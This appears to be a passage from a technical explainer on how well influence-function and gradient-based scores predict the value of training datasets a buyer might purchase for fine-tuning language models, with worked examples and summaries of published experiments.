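| 512 passages of 128 tokens | 48 | 0.842 (0.480) | 0.825 (0.432) | 0.734 (0.372) |
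| 512 passages of 256 tokens | 48 | 0.810 (0.420) | 0.787 (0.383) | 0.672 (0.321) |
| 1,024 passages of 256 tokens | 96 | 0.785 (0.393) | 0.471 (0.223) | 0.327 (0.158) |

Doubling the number of passages also doubled the number of steps. This hardly changed the correlation at the lowest learning rate but halved it at the highest. A run of 96 steps is still short, since one pass through 64,000 examples in batches of 128 takes 500 steps.

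The digit networks cover a wider range of learning rates. For the simplest network, the correlation with the AdamW formula fell from 0.948 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ to 0.043 at 10⁻². When Deng and colleagues trained the same network with plain gradient descent, the plain formula did better, with correlations from 0.969 down to 0.349. The AdamW formula's correlation fell as low as 0.015 on those runs, so its advantage comes from matching the optimiser.

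Accuracy also depends on when in the run an example is used. Within a single batch near the end of training, the AdamW formula ranked the examples almost perfectly at all three learning rates that Deng and colleagues plotted. It ranked examples much less accurately early in the run. The optimiser also accounted for a larger share of the plain formula's error late in the run and at low learning rates. Matching the optimiser therefore helps most in short runs with low learning rates, where influence scores are already most accurate.

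### Estimating the error without retraining

Deng and colleagues also derived a formula for the rough size of the error that step $t$ adds to parameter $i$:

$$|r_{t,i}| \sim \eta_t\left(\frac{\lVert \dot\theta_t \rVert^2}{\sqrt{v_{t,i}}} + \frac{[H_t\,\dot\theta_t]_i^2}{v_{t,i}}\right)$$

Here $\dot\theta_t$ is the displacement that the influence formula predicts at that step, and $H_t$ is the Hessian on the step's batch. The first term comes from changes in the curvature as the parameters move, and the second from AdamW's use of squared gradients. Both contain the square of the displacement, so the error is about four times as large for an example that moves the model twice as far.

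Adding up these errors over the run gives each example an error score. The calculation requires one extra Hessian-vector product per step and no retraining. Across 4,992 training examples, the error score had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error in the predicted parameters. Deng and colleagues tested the score only on the digit networks. It measures error in the parameters, not in the loss, so a buyer could use it to find candidates whose influence scores it should trust less, but not to correct those scores.

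All of these results concern changes far smaller than a data purchase. In the Llama test, the change involved one of the 8 examples in one of 64 batches. A buyer who adds 10,000 examples makes thousands of such changes in one run, and each alters the model that the next one affects. The test's correlation of 0.665 is therefore an optimistic estimate of how well the same method would rank datasets under similar training.

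### The fragility debate

Researchers had doubts about influence functions in deep networks before anyone used them on large language models. Schioppa and colleagues summarise *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) and another 2021 paper as finding that influence rankings correlated weakly with rankings from actual retraining, and that the correlation depended heavily on the training settings.

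Bae and colleagues offered one explanation in 2022, showing that for networks that aren't fully trained, the usual calculation estimates the proximal Bregman response instead of the effect of retraining. Schioppa and colleagues offered another in 2023. They examined five assumptions behind influence functions and concluded that researchers could work around four. The fifth, that a small change in the training data causes a proportionally small change in the final parameters, fails as the runs with and without that change drift apart. Schioppa and colleagues recommended testing influence functions on a limited number of fine-tuning steps and reporting accuracy at each step.

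They also showed that scores can be useful over such a short period. To correct a wrong prediction, they found the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the right answer, and trained on them for at most 50 steps. For BERT this worked much better than relabelling random examples that had the same wrong label. For the ResNet, whose scores were less accurate, it raised the success rate by only 2% on average.

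Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) also used further training as the standard of comparison in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*. They continued training the finished model with and without an example, which removed the effect of extra training alone, and averaged over random data orders. They compared eight methods on tabular, image and text data. First-order methods such as the gradient dot product sometimes predicted the effects well at first but got worse as training continued. Inverse-Hessian scores were steadier, but never as accurate as the first-order methods at their best.

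For a longer run, the inverse-Hessian score may therefore hold up better than the dot product, but its stability is no proof of accuracy.

### Deleting and up-weighting examples in language models

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in recent studies, removing examples chosen by influence, or giving them more weight, often had little advantage over doing the same with random examples. It cites *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Zhe Li and three co-authors, 2025) as one of these studies.

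In their own test, Luo and colleagues tried to change how often four models, with one to seven billion parameters, declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used 300 such questions with suitable replies to calculate inverse-Hessian scores for 64,000 fine-tuning examples. They then selected the 1,600 examples with the highest scores, which should make a model decline more often, and the 1,600 with the lowest, which should make it decline less often. For each change to the data, they fine-tuned the base model again with the examples in the same order.

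Doubling the weight of the selected examples or deleting them had weak and inconsistent effects, some in the wrong direction. Neither change reliably beat the same change to random examples. Selecting 800 or 3,200 examples or using other weights also showed no clear pattern.

They found the same with refusals of harmful requests. On the HarmBench safety test, where a higher score is better, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 0.841 after ordinary fine-tuning. Doubling the weight of the examples predicted to help lowered the score to 0.816, and doubling the weight of those predicted to harm raised it to 0.863. Both changes are small, but they are in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

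Rewriting the answers in the same examples worked much better. When Luo and colleagues replaced the answers in the lowest-scoring examples with statements saying that the model could not answer, the seven-billion-parameter model declined 63% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 47% after ordinary fine-tuning. Rewriting random examples raised the rate only to 50%. The scores had identified examples that mattered for the behaviour, even though they poorly predicted the effect of more or less training on the original answers.

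This is a serious warning for a buyer, because buying data has a similar effect to giving data more weight. But the experiment doesn't isolate the error caused by a long run. It changed 1,600 examples at once, and it measured whether models declined to answer, while the scores estimated the probability of particular replies. A change in the data could lower the loss on those replies without changing how often the model gives one of them.

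### Evidence that a straight line can be accurate

Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, measured how far a model's outputs depart from a straight-line prediction. The average relative error was 1.0% for a network trained on photographs, 2.4% for a small language-model-style network learning arithmetic, and 0.4% for a robot-control task. They also tested models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on judging the sentiment of film reviews and following a series of coin flips:

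| Model | Film reviews | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 0.0076 | 0.0065 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.0075 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.00077 | 0.0015 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 0.00074 | 0.00085 |

These errors look tiny, and the two largest models have the smallest, but the large models' results may show nothing about fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues present the errors as support for using a straight line around a model's starting parameters. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they describe both tasks as placing different examples in a prompt while the model's parameters stay fixed. For such tasks, according to the appendix, the straight line predicts the effect of changing the prompt's *embeddings*, the numbers that represent its words inside the model.

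A small error in the predicted loss can also mean a large error in an example's estimated effect. Suppose the evaluation loss is 1.000 and an example would lower it by 0.001. A 1% error in the predicted loss is 0.01, ten times the effect. The estimate is useful only if the predictions with and without the example are wrong by nearly the same amount, so that most of the error cancels when the buyer subtracts them.

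Zhang and colleagues found that on the arithmetic tasks, where the straight-line error was 2.4%, rankings from influence functions had correlations of only 0.03 and 0.01 with the results of training on different subsets. On the robot-control task, the correlation was 0.71. They also tested logistic regression on breast cancer records, retraining without each example in turn, and the influence estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the true effects.

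### Why the findings differ

The table compares the size of the change and the length of the training that followed.

| Test | Change to the data | Training after the change | Agreement with the true effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, logistic regression | One example removed | Retraining to the optimum | 0.97 |
| Deng and colleagues, GPT-2, AdamW formula | One example left out of one step | Up to 96 steps | 0.33 to 0.84 |
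| Deng and colleagues, Llama, AdamW formula | One example left out of one step | Up to 64 steps | 0.28 to 0.67 |
| Schioppa and colleagues, BERT | One example given slightly less weight | Measured at each step | High at first, then about 0 |
| Luo and colleagues, four language models | 1,600 examples deleted or doubled | 500 steps | No reliable advantage over random choice |

How far the parameters move probably explains much of the difference. The sum of the learning rates over all training steps gives a rough measure of this movement. It is about 0.00012, including warmup, for Deng and colleagues' Llama run with the highest learning rate. For Luo and colleagues' OLMo2 runs, which peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁵, it is about 0.0075, or 60 times as much. The models differ, so the comparison is only approximate, but the runs with small sums are the ones in which the scores worked.

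**How new the task is** also matters. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) analyses a simple network with three layers, in which training changes two. After one step, the only part of the output that a straight line misses is proportional to

$$\eta_W\, \eta_U\, \chi^2$$

Here $\eta_W$ and $\eta_U$ are the learning rates of the two layers, and $\chi$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the model's output. $\chi$ is small when the model already does the task fairly well. If $\chi$ falls from 1 to 0.1, the missing part shrinks a hundredfold. The paper concludes that a straight line can describe fine-tuning in this network but not the initial training.

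The estimate should therefore be more accurate for data that refines a skill the model already has than for data that teaches it a new one. Buyers often purchase data to teach a model new skills, so the scores may be least reliable for the most valuable datasets.

Averaging influence estimates over many examples reduces the error if the examples' errors are unrelated. The average error over 10,000 examples is then about one hundredth of a typical example's error. This may be one reason why influence scores work better for ranking large groups than for ranking single examples. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the examples share, as when the learning rate is so high that every estimate overstates the drop in loss.

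Accuracy also depends on the curvature of the loss. Zhang and colleagues found that during ordinary training on an arithmetic task, the total curvature kept rising, and the accuracy of a linear model of the data's effects eventually fell to a correlation of 0.01. With training methods that keep the curvature low, the accuracy stayed roughly constant. These methods also change the model itself, so they make sense only if the buyer is willing to use the resulting model.

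### Separating approximation error from chance

Even a perfect estimate of the average effect can disagree with a single pair of training runs, because drift can turn a small early difference between random seeds into a large one. If the true effects of the candidates have a spread (standard deviation) of $s$, and chance adds a spread of $\sigma$ to each measured effect, the highest correlation that a perfect estimate can expect is

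$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2/R}}$$

where $R$ is the number of times the buyer repeats each measurement with new seeds. If the noise is twice the spread of the true effects, a perfect estimate has an expected correlation of only 0.45 when $R = 1$. It rises to 0.71 with 4 repetitions and 0.89 with 16. A buyer who sees 0.45 after one repetition cannot tell whether the estimate is bad or the measurement is noisy.

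Repeating the runs with the same data order in both versions removes most of the noise. Schioppa, Deng, Luo and their colleagues all did this, so reshuffling cannot explain their poor results. But each result then describes only one order. The buyer doesn't know in advance which order the final run will use and usually wants the average effect, which is why Wei and colleagues include an average over orders in their definition.

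A buyer can measure the noise by fine-tuning on its existing data a few times with different seeds. Suppose the final evaluation losses have a standard deviation of 0.01 and a dataset is estimated to reduce the loss by 0.003. If the runs with and without the dataset use independent seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.014. The buyer would need about 90 pairs of runs before the average effect was twice its standard error. Using the same seed and data order for both runs in each pair may reduce this number if the runs stay close enough for their noise to cancel.

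More repetitions reduce only the noise. If the estimate and the measured effect still disagree once the noise is small, the cause is the approximation or a formula that doesn't fit the training.

### Signs that a run is too long

The buyer can check most of the warning signs with a *baseline run*, which follows the planned schedule on old data alone.

One way to check the estimate is to compare the baseline run's predicted and actual change in evaluation loss. The predicted change is the dot product of the evaluation gradient at the start and the total change in the parameters. If it is far from the actual change, the starting gradient is a poor guide to the loss at the end of the run. In the ten-point example, ten steps on the point at 2 with a learning rate of 0.1 give a predicted loss of −0.80 and an actual loss of 0.05. The check needs only one dot product after the run, but it can miss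 errors in directions where the old data doesn't move the parameters.

The buyer can score the same candidates at the start and end of the run. A few hundred examples are enough for a first look. If many scores change sign, or the two rankings have a low Spearman correlation, the buyer should not rely on the starting scores. Agreement is encouraging but doesn't prove that either ranking is right.

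A buyer can check whether a trajectory-based ranking is stable by changing the learning rate or the number of steps. If the ranking changes completely when the buyer halves the schedule, the decision depends on details that may change before the real run.

A learning rate or run length well beyond those in the published tests is reason enough for caution. Deng and colleagues used models of up to a billion parameters, and their longest language-model run in the accuracy tests was 96 steps. Their results don't justify confidence in a ranking for a run of thousands of steps on a much larger model.

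### Ways to keep the estimate useful

The simplest remedy is to recalculate the scores at later checkpoints. This replaces old gradients with ones closer to those the candidate would have in the real run. Each recalculation needs a new gradient for every candidate, so if the seller hasn't handed over the data, it has to take part again.

Wei and colleagues derived a formula that makes part of this correction from the starting model. For an added example, with the usual damping $\lambda$, it gives

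$$\text{loss reduction}(z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, g_{\text{eval}}^\top (H + \lambda I)^{-1}\left(g_z + H_z\,\Delta_{\text{base}}\right)$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{base}}$ is the estimated change in the parameters from further training on the old data, and $H_z$ is the Hessian of the candidate's loss. The term $H_z \Delta_{\text{base}}$ is the predicted change in the candidate's gradient after that training. The correction is itself a linear approximation, so it suits only a model that is close to the end of training.

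A buyer can also predict a shorter part of the run. Deng and colleagues tested this by choosing data during training. At each step they drew a batch of candidates, estimated how each would affect the evaluation loss $K$ steps later, and trained on the best. A larger $K$ captures later effects but accumulates more error. On the digit network, the best $K$ was 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴.

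For Llama, choosing half of the examples in each batch by looking two steps ahead gave a final *perplexity* ($e$ raised to the loss) of 1.886. Choosing half of the data using scores from a complete earlier run gave 1.957, which means the loss was 0.037 higher. When 80% of the examples were kept, the results were almost equal, at 1.933 and 1.939. Neither comparison includes random selection, so they don't show how much either method improves on it.

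Estimating how an example will affect the loss a few training steps later requires access to the data during training, so before a sale the buyer can do it only with a sample. The estimate also covers only those few steps, and an example that lowers the loss after two steps may not lower it after two thousand.

Matching the optimiser is worthwhile whenever the buyer uses a trajectory-based score, but a rough correction may not be enough. Schioppa and colleagues tried rescaling BERT's gradients to account for Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW is derived, and the predictions got worse. Deng and colleagues' formula also tracks the optimiser's running averages from step to step. The baseline run has to save these averages along with the parameters, because the buyer cannot recover them from the final model alone.

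## Scoring whole datasets instead of single examples

The scores described so far apply to one example, but sellers offer datasets. The usual way to score a dataset is to add up the scores of its examples. For a dataset $D$ of $k$ examples and a buyer with $n$ examples of its own, the inverse-Hessian score becomes

$$\text{loss reduction}(D) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z \in D} g_{\text{eval}}^\top H^{-1} g_z = \frac{k}{n}\, g_{\text{eval}}^\top H^{-1}\, \bar g_D$$

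where $\bar g_D$ is the dataset's average gradient. The two forms are equal, so the buyer can average the gradients first and multiply once. *TiKMiX* (2025), a method for choosing the mix of text for a language model's initial training, accumulates gradients over a whole domain because scoring every example at that scale would take too much computation. Averaging first saves work but doesn't change the result. The score of two datasets together is still the sum of their separate scores, and real gains rarely behave like this.

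### Adding copies of one example

Suppose a seller in the ten-point example offers $k$ copies of the point at 2. Each copy has an estimated loss reduction of 0.2, so the summed estimate is $0.2k$. Retraining moves the parameter to $2k/(10 + k)$.

| Copies of $x = 2$ | Summed estimate | New parameter | True loss reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.182 | 0.165 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
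| 30 | 6.0 | 1.500 | 0.375 |
| 90 | 18.0 | 1.800 | 0.180 |

With three copies, the estimated gain exceeds the starting loss of 0.5, the most any dataset could remove. The true gain peaks at ten copies, when the parameter reaches the buyer's target of 1. Further copies pull the parameter past the target, and 90 copies lower the loss barely more than one copy does.

Summing the scores favours the largest dataset, and dividing by the number of examples doesn't solve the problem. The average score is 0.2 in every row, so it can't show that ten copies are a better purchase than one or thirty. Because the average ignores size, it is suitable only for comparing datasets of about the same size.

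### Why the gains don't add up

The first-order formula assumes that the new data has a small weight, but thirty copies have three times the weight of everything the buyer owns. Keeping the average curvature of the new data, $H_D$, gives a better estimate of the parameter shift:

$$\Delta \approx -\frac{k}{n}\left(H + \frac{k}{n} H_D\right)^{-1} \bar g_D$$

If the new data has the same curvature as the old, this simplifies to

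$$\Delta \approx -\frac{k}{n + k}\, H^{-1}\, \bar g_D$$

The fraction $k/n$, which can grow without limit, has become $k/(n+k)$, the new data's share of the combined training set. In the ten-point example, this formula gives the exact shift for any number of copies. Subtracting half the square of the shift also accounts for the curvature of the evaluation loss. This gives the true reductions, $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ for ten copies and $1.5 - 1.125 = 0.375$ for thirty. A buyer comparing datasets of different sizes can multiply each average score by $k/(n+k)$ as a rough correction.

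The examples in a purchase can also overlap with each other. Konrad and Kuschnig derive the exact effect of removing a whole set of examples from a linear regression. The same algebra for adding a set gives

$$\Delta = \left(X^\top X + X_D^\top X_D\right)^{-1} X_D^\top r_D$$

Here $X$ and $X_D$ contain the features of the old and new examples, one row per example, and $r_D$ contains the old model's errors on the new examples. The product $X_D^\top r_D$ is a sum over the new examples, so they interact only through the inverted matrix, which depends on the whole set. Each additional example of the same kind makes the matrix being inverted larger in the same direction, so the next one moves the parameters less.

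*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how a language model learns grammar, lists this redundancy among its limitations. Removing one sentence may change nothing if the model can learn the same rule from many others, and only removing the whole group would show the effect. For a buyer, this redundancy means the first part of a dataset may supply most of its value.

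Interactions can also make a combination better than its parts. In the ten-point example, adding ten copies of 4 moves the parameter to 2 and leaves the loss unchanged. Adding ten copies of −1 moves it to −0.5 and raises the loss by 0.625. Adding both datasets moves it to 1 and removes the entire loss, but a buyer who judged them separately would refuse both.

The score partly accounts for overlap with data the buyer already owns. If a seller offers an exact copy of the buyer's training data, the gradients sum to zero at the optimum, so the score is correctly zero. If the model hasn't finished learning that data, however, a copy can score well even though the buyer could get the same gain by training longer. Duplicates cause another error if the buyer plans to delete them after the purchase, because the score estimates the effect of training on them twice. Deleting them before scoring avoids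 this error.

When the training budget is fixed, every step on new data replaces a step on something else. Suppose each step on dataset A lowers the loss by 0.0004 and each step on dataset B lowers it by 0.0002. With 100 steps, training on A alone gives an estimated reduction of 0.04. Splitting the steps equally between A and B gives only 0.03, so adding B makes the result worse even though B lowers the loss on its own. Adding the stand-alone estimates for A (0.04) and B (0.02) would give 0.06, but that reduction would take 200 steps.

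### Tests that removed groups of data

Summed influence scores can rank groups of examples well even when the totals are badly wrong. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regressions on five datasets, including hospital records, spam emails and handwritten digits. They removed groups making up 0.25% to 25% of the training data, retrained, and compared the real effects with the summed scores.

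One study tested the approximation on up to 1,700 groups of training examples per dataset, in an attempt to make it fail. Removing a random group usually leaves a model almost unchanged, so most of the groups contained examples that resembled each other or that all strongly influenced the same test case. A dataset for sale is more like one of these groups than like a random sample.

The predicted and actual effects had Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, even though the predictions were often far from the right size. The scores usually understated the damage from removing groups that were helping the model. Koh and colleagues note that this error reverses when data is added, as it does for single examples, but their experiments only removed data.

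They also proved that a good ranking isn't guaranteed. Their formula for removing $k$ copies of one example has a counterpart for adding them, in which the true shift is roughly the summed estimate divided by $1 + kh$, where $h$ is the example's leverage against the old data. Leverage is high if the buyer owns little that resembles the example. Suppose two datasets each contain 100 copies of one example and have the same summed estimate, but $h$ is 0.001 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The divisors are then 1.1 and 11, so the first dataset moves the model ten times as far. Summed scores therefore overstate the effect most for data unlike anything the buyer has, which is often why the buyer wants it.

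Koh and colleagues constructed a case in which the summed score and a more accurate estimate had opposite signs for some groups. They chose those groups to produce the failure, and the summed score did not fail this badly on any of their real datasets.

In one of their two tests on naturally occurring groups, 28 automatic rules had labelled sentences about chemicals and diseases. A rule's influence grew with the number of sentences it labelled but had no clear relation to the share it labelled correctly. Each rule gave only one of the two possible labels, so a rule that labelled many sentences shifted the balance between the labels, which helped on one kind of test case and hurt on the other. A buyer who looks only at the total across all test cases would miss these opposite effects.

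The second test used examples that 380 paid workers had written for a benchmark of logical reasoning about sentences. Scores for each worker's contribution correlated with the results of retraining at 0.77 to 0.86. The number of examples a worker wrote didn't predict that worker's influence, and workers who improved the model on fiction tended to make it worse on travel writing and government documents. The paper is inconsistent about the most prolific worker, who wrote 35,000 examples. It reports a negative influence for this worker, which by its definition means that removing the examples should lower the loss, but it also reports that removing them made performance worse.

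In most of the tests, the Newton step matched the real effects much more closely than the summed scores did. It needs a separate matrix for each candidate dataset, but a buyer choosing among ten datasets needs only ten matrices, so the better estimate may be practical for a model of moderate size.

### Ranking datasets for simple models

Xu and colleagues tested the buyer's problem of ranking unseen datasets, whereas Koh and colleagues removed data the model had already been trained on. Xu and colleagues score a dataset by averaging over its examples. Within each experiment, all the candidates were about the same size, so the results don't show whether the score can compare a small dataset with a large one. In the results below, both rankings run from best to worst, which sets aside the sign error in the printed formula.

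| Data | Candidates | What varied | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | Share of 1s and 7s with swapped labels | 0.96 |
| Planes and cars, all candidates | 100 | Share of cars | 0.923 |
| Planes and cars, at most 45% cars | Part of the above | Share of cars | 0.908 |
| Planes and cars, at least 55% cars | Part of the above | Share of cars | 0.247 |
| Breast cancer records | 100 | Random selection | 0.88 |
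| Breast cancer, up to a fifth of labels wrong | 100 | Share of wrong labels | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer, up to half of labels wrong | 100 | Share of wrong labels | 0.84 |
| Breast cancer, 10 of 30 features missing | 100 | Random selection | 0.81 |

In the digit experiment, the buyer started with 1% of the training images, and each candidate contained almost 10%. Each purchase would have given the new data about ten times the weight of the old, far outside the range where the first-order formula can predict the size of the gain. The ranking of the ten candidates was still nearly perfect, with a correlation of 0.96, which could come from swapping three pairs of neighbours.

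The choice of candidate datasets probably explains this success. They were the same size and differed only in their share of wrong labels, which ranged from 10% of the 1s and 7s swapped to all of them. When datasets vary only in quality, an estimate can exaggerate every gain and still rank them correctly. The comparison with fine-tuning also depended on the settings, since short fine-tuning runs ranked the digit datasets perfectly when given four times the computation and a well-chosen learning rate.

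The weak result among candidates with many cars looks like the overshoot in the ten-point example. This buyer had too few cars, so the first additional ones help a lot. The benefit levels off as the combined data approaches balance, but the score keeps rising with every car. The narrower range of candidates can't fully explain the weak result, because the candidates with few cars covered an equally narrow range and had a correlation of 0.908.

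The breast cancer candidate datasets contained only 30 records each. Averages over ten repetitions stayed above 0.8 under every kind of damage, but when features were missing, the standard deviation across repetitions rose from 0.08 to 0.21. A buyer with incomplete records could therefore easily get a much worse ranking than the average.

### A correction for overlapping datasets

All of these tests ranked datasets one at a time, but a buyer who can afford three datasets needs the best combination. *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (Zeng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction for that case.

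Suppose the buyer takes one training step on the sum of the gradients from a set $S$ of datasets, where $g_i$ is the average gradient of dataset $i$. Keeping the second-order term gives

$$\text{loss reduction}(S) \approx \eta \sum_{i \in S} g_{\text{eval}}^\top g_i \;-\; \frac{\eta^2}{2} \sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} g_i^\top H_{\text{eval}}\, g_j$$

The first part is the ordinary sum of gradient dot products. In the second part, the terms with $i = j$ correct each dataset's own estimate, and the other terms account for interactions between datasets. For two datasets, the combined gain is the sum of the separate gains minus $\eta^2 g_1^\top H_{\text{eval}}\, g_2$. The subtracted term is positive when both datasets push the model in the same direction, and negative when one offsets the other's side effects.

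The ten-point example confirms this. At a learning rate of 0.1, a step on one point at 2 lowers the loss by 0.18. A step on the summed gradients of two such points moves the parameter to 0.4 and lowers the loss by 0.32, which is 0.04 less than twice the one-point reduction, 0.36. This difference equals $0.1^2 \times (-2) \times 1 \times (-2)$.

To avoid calculating the Hessian of the evaluation loss, Zeng and colleagues assume the same curvature in every direction. The interaction between two datasets then depends only on the dot product of their gradients. With the learning rate and the curvature both set to 1, the score of a combination is

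$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} K_{ij}, \qquad \beta_i = g_{\text{eval}}^\top g_i, \quad K_{ij} = g_i^\top g_j$$

Their example has an evaluation gradient of $(1, 1)$ and three datasets. Datasets 1 and 2 both have gradient $(1, 0.1)$, and dataset 3 has gradient $(0, 1)$. The dot products with the evaluation gradient are 1.1, 1.1 and 1, so a buyer who takes the top two gets datasets 1 and 2, which have the same gradient. The table applies the corrected score to the possible purchases.

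| Purchase | Sum of dot products | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1.1 | 0.595 |
| 3 alone | 1.0 | 0.500 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.2 | 0.180 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.1 | 0.995 |
| All three | 3.2 | 0.480 |

Datasets 1 and 3 are the best pair, because their gradients add up to $(1, 1.1)$, almost exactly the direction the buyer needs. Buying datasets 1 and 2 together is worse than buying dataset 1 alone, because the doubled step goes too far in the first direction.

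The penalty depends on the step size. With a learning rate below about 0.11 and the same curvature, datasets 1 and 2 would be the better pair, since neither would use up the available gain. A buyer therefore has to match the penalty to the planned training, because too strong a penalty will lead it to pay for variety it doesn't need, and too weak a penalty will lead it to pay for duplicates.

Zeng and colleagues also give every dataset a weight $w_i$, instead of only choosing whether to include it. They find the weights that minimise

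$$\frac{1}{2}\, w^\top K w - \lambda\, \beta^\top w$$

subject to a limit on the total size of the weights. The number $\lambda$ is larger when the learning rate or the curvature is smaller. Apart from a constant, this is half the squared distance between the weighted sum of the datasets' gradients and $\lambda g_{\text{eval}}$. The method is a form of *kernel mean matching*, which statisticians developed for reweighting training data until its average resembles that of the test data. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best weights quickly.

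In the example, with $\lambda = 1$, weights of 1, 0 and 0.9 reproduce the evaluation gradient exactly. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 also reproduce it exactly and have the same total, so the method can't determine how to divide the credit between identical datasets. The buyer would choose dataset 3 and one of the other two under either set of weights, but a single dataset's weight is a poor measure of its value.

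### Ranking datasets for language models

To test whether these scores predict real gains, Zeng and colleagues took Danish as the buyer's target and eight other languages as datasets for sale: English, Dutch, Swedish, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Tamil. They fine-tuned a language model on Danish plus each of the 56 possible sets of three. The true gain is the Danish validation loss after training on Danish alone minus the loss after training on Danish and the three other languages.

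Zeng and colleagues compared two ways to describe each dataset. The one-step score uses the dataset's gradient at the starting model. The other score uses a *task vector*, the total change in the parameters after briefly fine-tuning the model on the dataset. Task vectors reflect more than one step of training, but they require a sample of the data and a short training run for every candidate. Both scores use cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the vectors, so they only rank the datasets.

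| Score | Spearman correlation with true gain | p-value | Overlap between predicted and true top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | −0.17 | 0.198 | 0 |
| One-step with correction | −0.13 | 0.353 | 2 |
| Task vectors | 0.18 | 0.182 | 2 |
| Task vectors with correction | 0.40 | 0.003 | 4 |

The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero if the two rankings were unrelated. By that standard, the one-step score gave no detectable information about which combination to buy. It found none of the ten best sets, while random choice would find 1.8 on average and none about 11% of the time.

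Task vectors with the correction did better, but a buyer following them would still have missed six of the ten best combinations. Random choice would do at least as well about 7% of the time, so the correlation is stronger evidence. But its p-value is probably too low, because the calculation treats the 56 sets as independent when they are combinations of only eight languages, each of which appears in 21 sets.

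Overlap can't be the main reason the one-step score failed, because correcting for overlap barely improved it. The gradient at the starting model was apparently a poor guide to what the model would learn from each language. The usual loss of accuracy over a long run may not explain this either, because the paper's standard fine-tuning for this model lasted only 25 steps of 16 examples each. Other possible causes are the optimiser, which the one-step score ignores, and noise in gradients calculated from small samples.

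Several things could explain the contrast with Xu and colleagues' high correlations. They trained convex models to an optimum, and their candidates differed along one scale. The languages differed in many ways at once, and their true gains may have been too close together for even a good score to separate them easily.

### How much the correction improves the final model

To test whether better rankings lead to a better model, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the datasets each method chose, and repeated the process with five random seeds. They kept the number of training steps the same however many datasets a method selected, so that no method benefited from longer training. The table shows average accuracy on general-knowledge questions in Danish and Marathi and on mathematics problems in Thai.

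| Method | Danish | Marathi | Thai mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 46.11% | 34.46% | 37.59% |
| One-step | 46.10% | 34.48% | 37.80% |
| One-step with correction | 46.18% | 34.60% | 42.06% |
| Task vectors | 46.26% | 34.37% | 38.62% |
| Task vectors with correction | 46.38% | 34.76% | 40.27% |

Choosing by one-step score was no better than choosing at random in Danish or Marathi. The best method beat random choice by 0.27 percentage points in Danish, or about 36 more correct answers out of 13,206, and by 0.30 points in Marathi. In Danish, the printed confidence intervals for task vectors with and without the correction overlap slightly, since one ends at 46.32 and the other begins at 46.31, although Zeng and colleagues write that they don't overlap.

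The gain in Thai was much larger, at about 4.5 points, but that is only 11 more correct answers on a test of 250 problems. Thai was also an unusually favourable case for the correction, because the datasets on offer were translations of the same 1,822 mathematics problems into different languages, so their content overlapped almost completely.

These figures also somewhat overstate every method's performance. Each is the best result across several purchase sizes, such as 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 languages. The researchers picked the size after seeing the test results, but a buyer has to choose it in advance.

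For instruction-following, Zeng and colleagues used scores from a one-billion-parameter model to choose data for larger models. Compared with uncorrected task vectors, the correction raised accuracy by 0.36 points on a model with 8 billion parameters, 2.04 points on one with 12 billion and 1.10 points on one with 70 billion. This suggests that a buyer can score data on a small model before training a larger one. The comparison doesn't include randomly chosen data, so it doesn't show how much scoring helps in general.

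One test measured the loss directly. Fine-tuning on Chinese together with four languages that had positive scores lowered the Chinese evaluation loss by 0.0062 compared with Chinese alone. Adding four languages with negative scores reduced that gain to 0.0010. The scores predicted the direction correctly, but the larger gain is less than 0.2% of a loss of about 3.39, and a buyer would have to decide whether that justifies buying four datasets.

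Fitting an additive model to actual training results didn't help much more. Zeng and colleagues trained on many random combinations of languages, with ten runs for every language on offer, and fitted one value per language to the results. In Danish, choosing by these values gave 45.99%, slightly below random choice, and a variant of the method gave 46.10%. The additive assumption and noise in the measured gains may each be part of the problem.

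### Choosing a combination

The correction is worth calculating because it takes little extra time once the buyer has the gradients. With 1,000 candidate groups, Zeng and colleagues took 89 minutes to calculate the one-step scores and about two and a half minutes to find the weights. A buyer with ten datasets can skip the weights, calculate the ten values of $\beta_i$ and the ten-by-ten table of $K_{ij}$, and then score all 1,023 combinations with simple arithmetic instead of training on each one.

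Scoring combinations directly also avoids a problem with negative weights. Suppose the evaluation gradient is $(1, 0)$ and two datasets have gradients $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$. The best weights are 1 and −1, because subtracting the second gradient cancels the second component of the first. But the buyer can't buy a negative amount of data, and the negative weight doesn't mean the second dataset would do harm on its own, since its dot product with the evaluation gradient is zero.

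The weights are useful for deciding which datasets to buy, but not how much of each to use. When Zeng and colleagues gave higher-scoring datasets a larger share of the training, every method's Danish accuracy was 0.09 to 0.19 percentage points lower than with equal shares.

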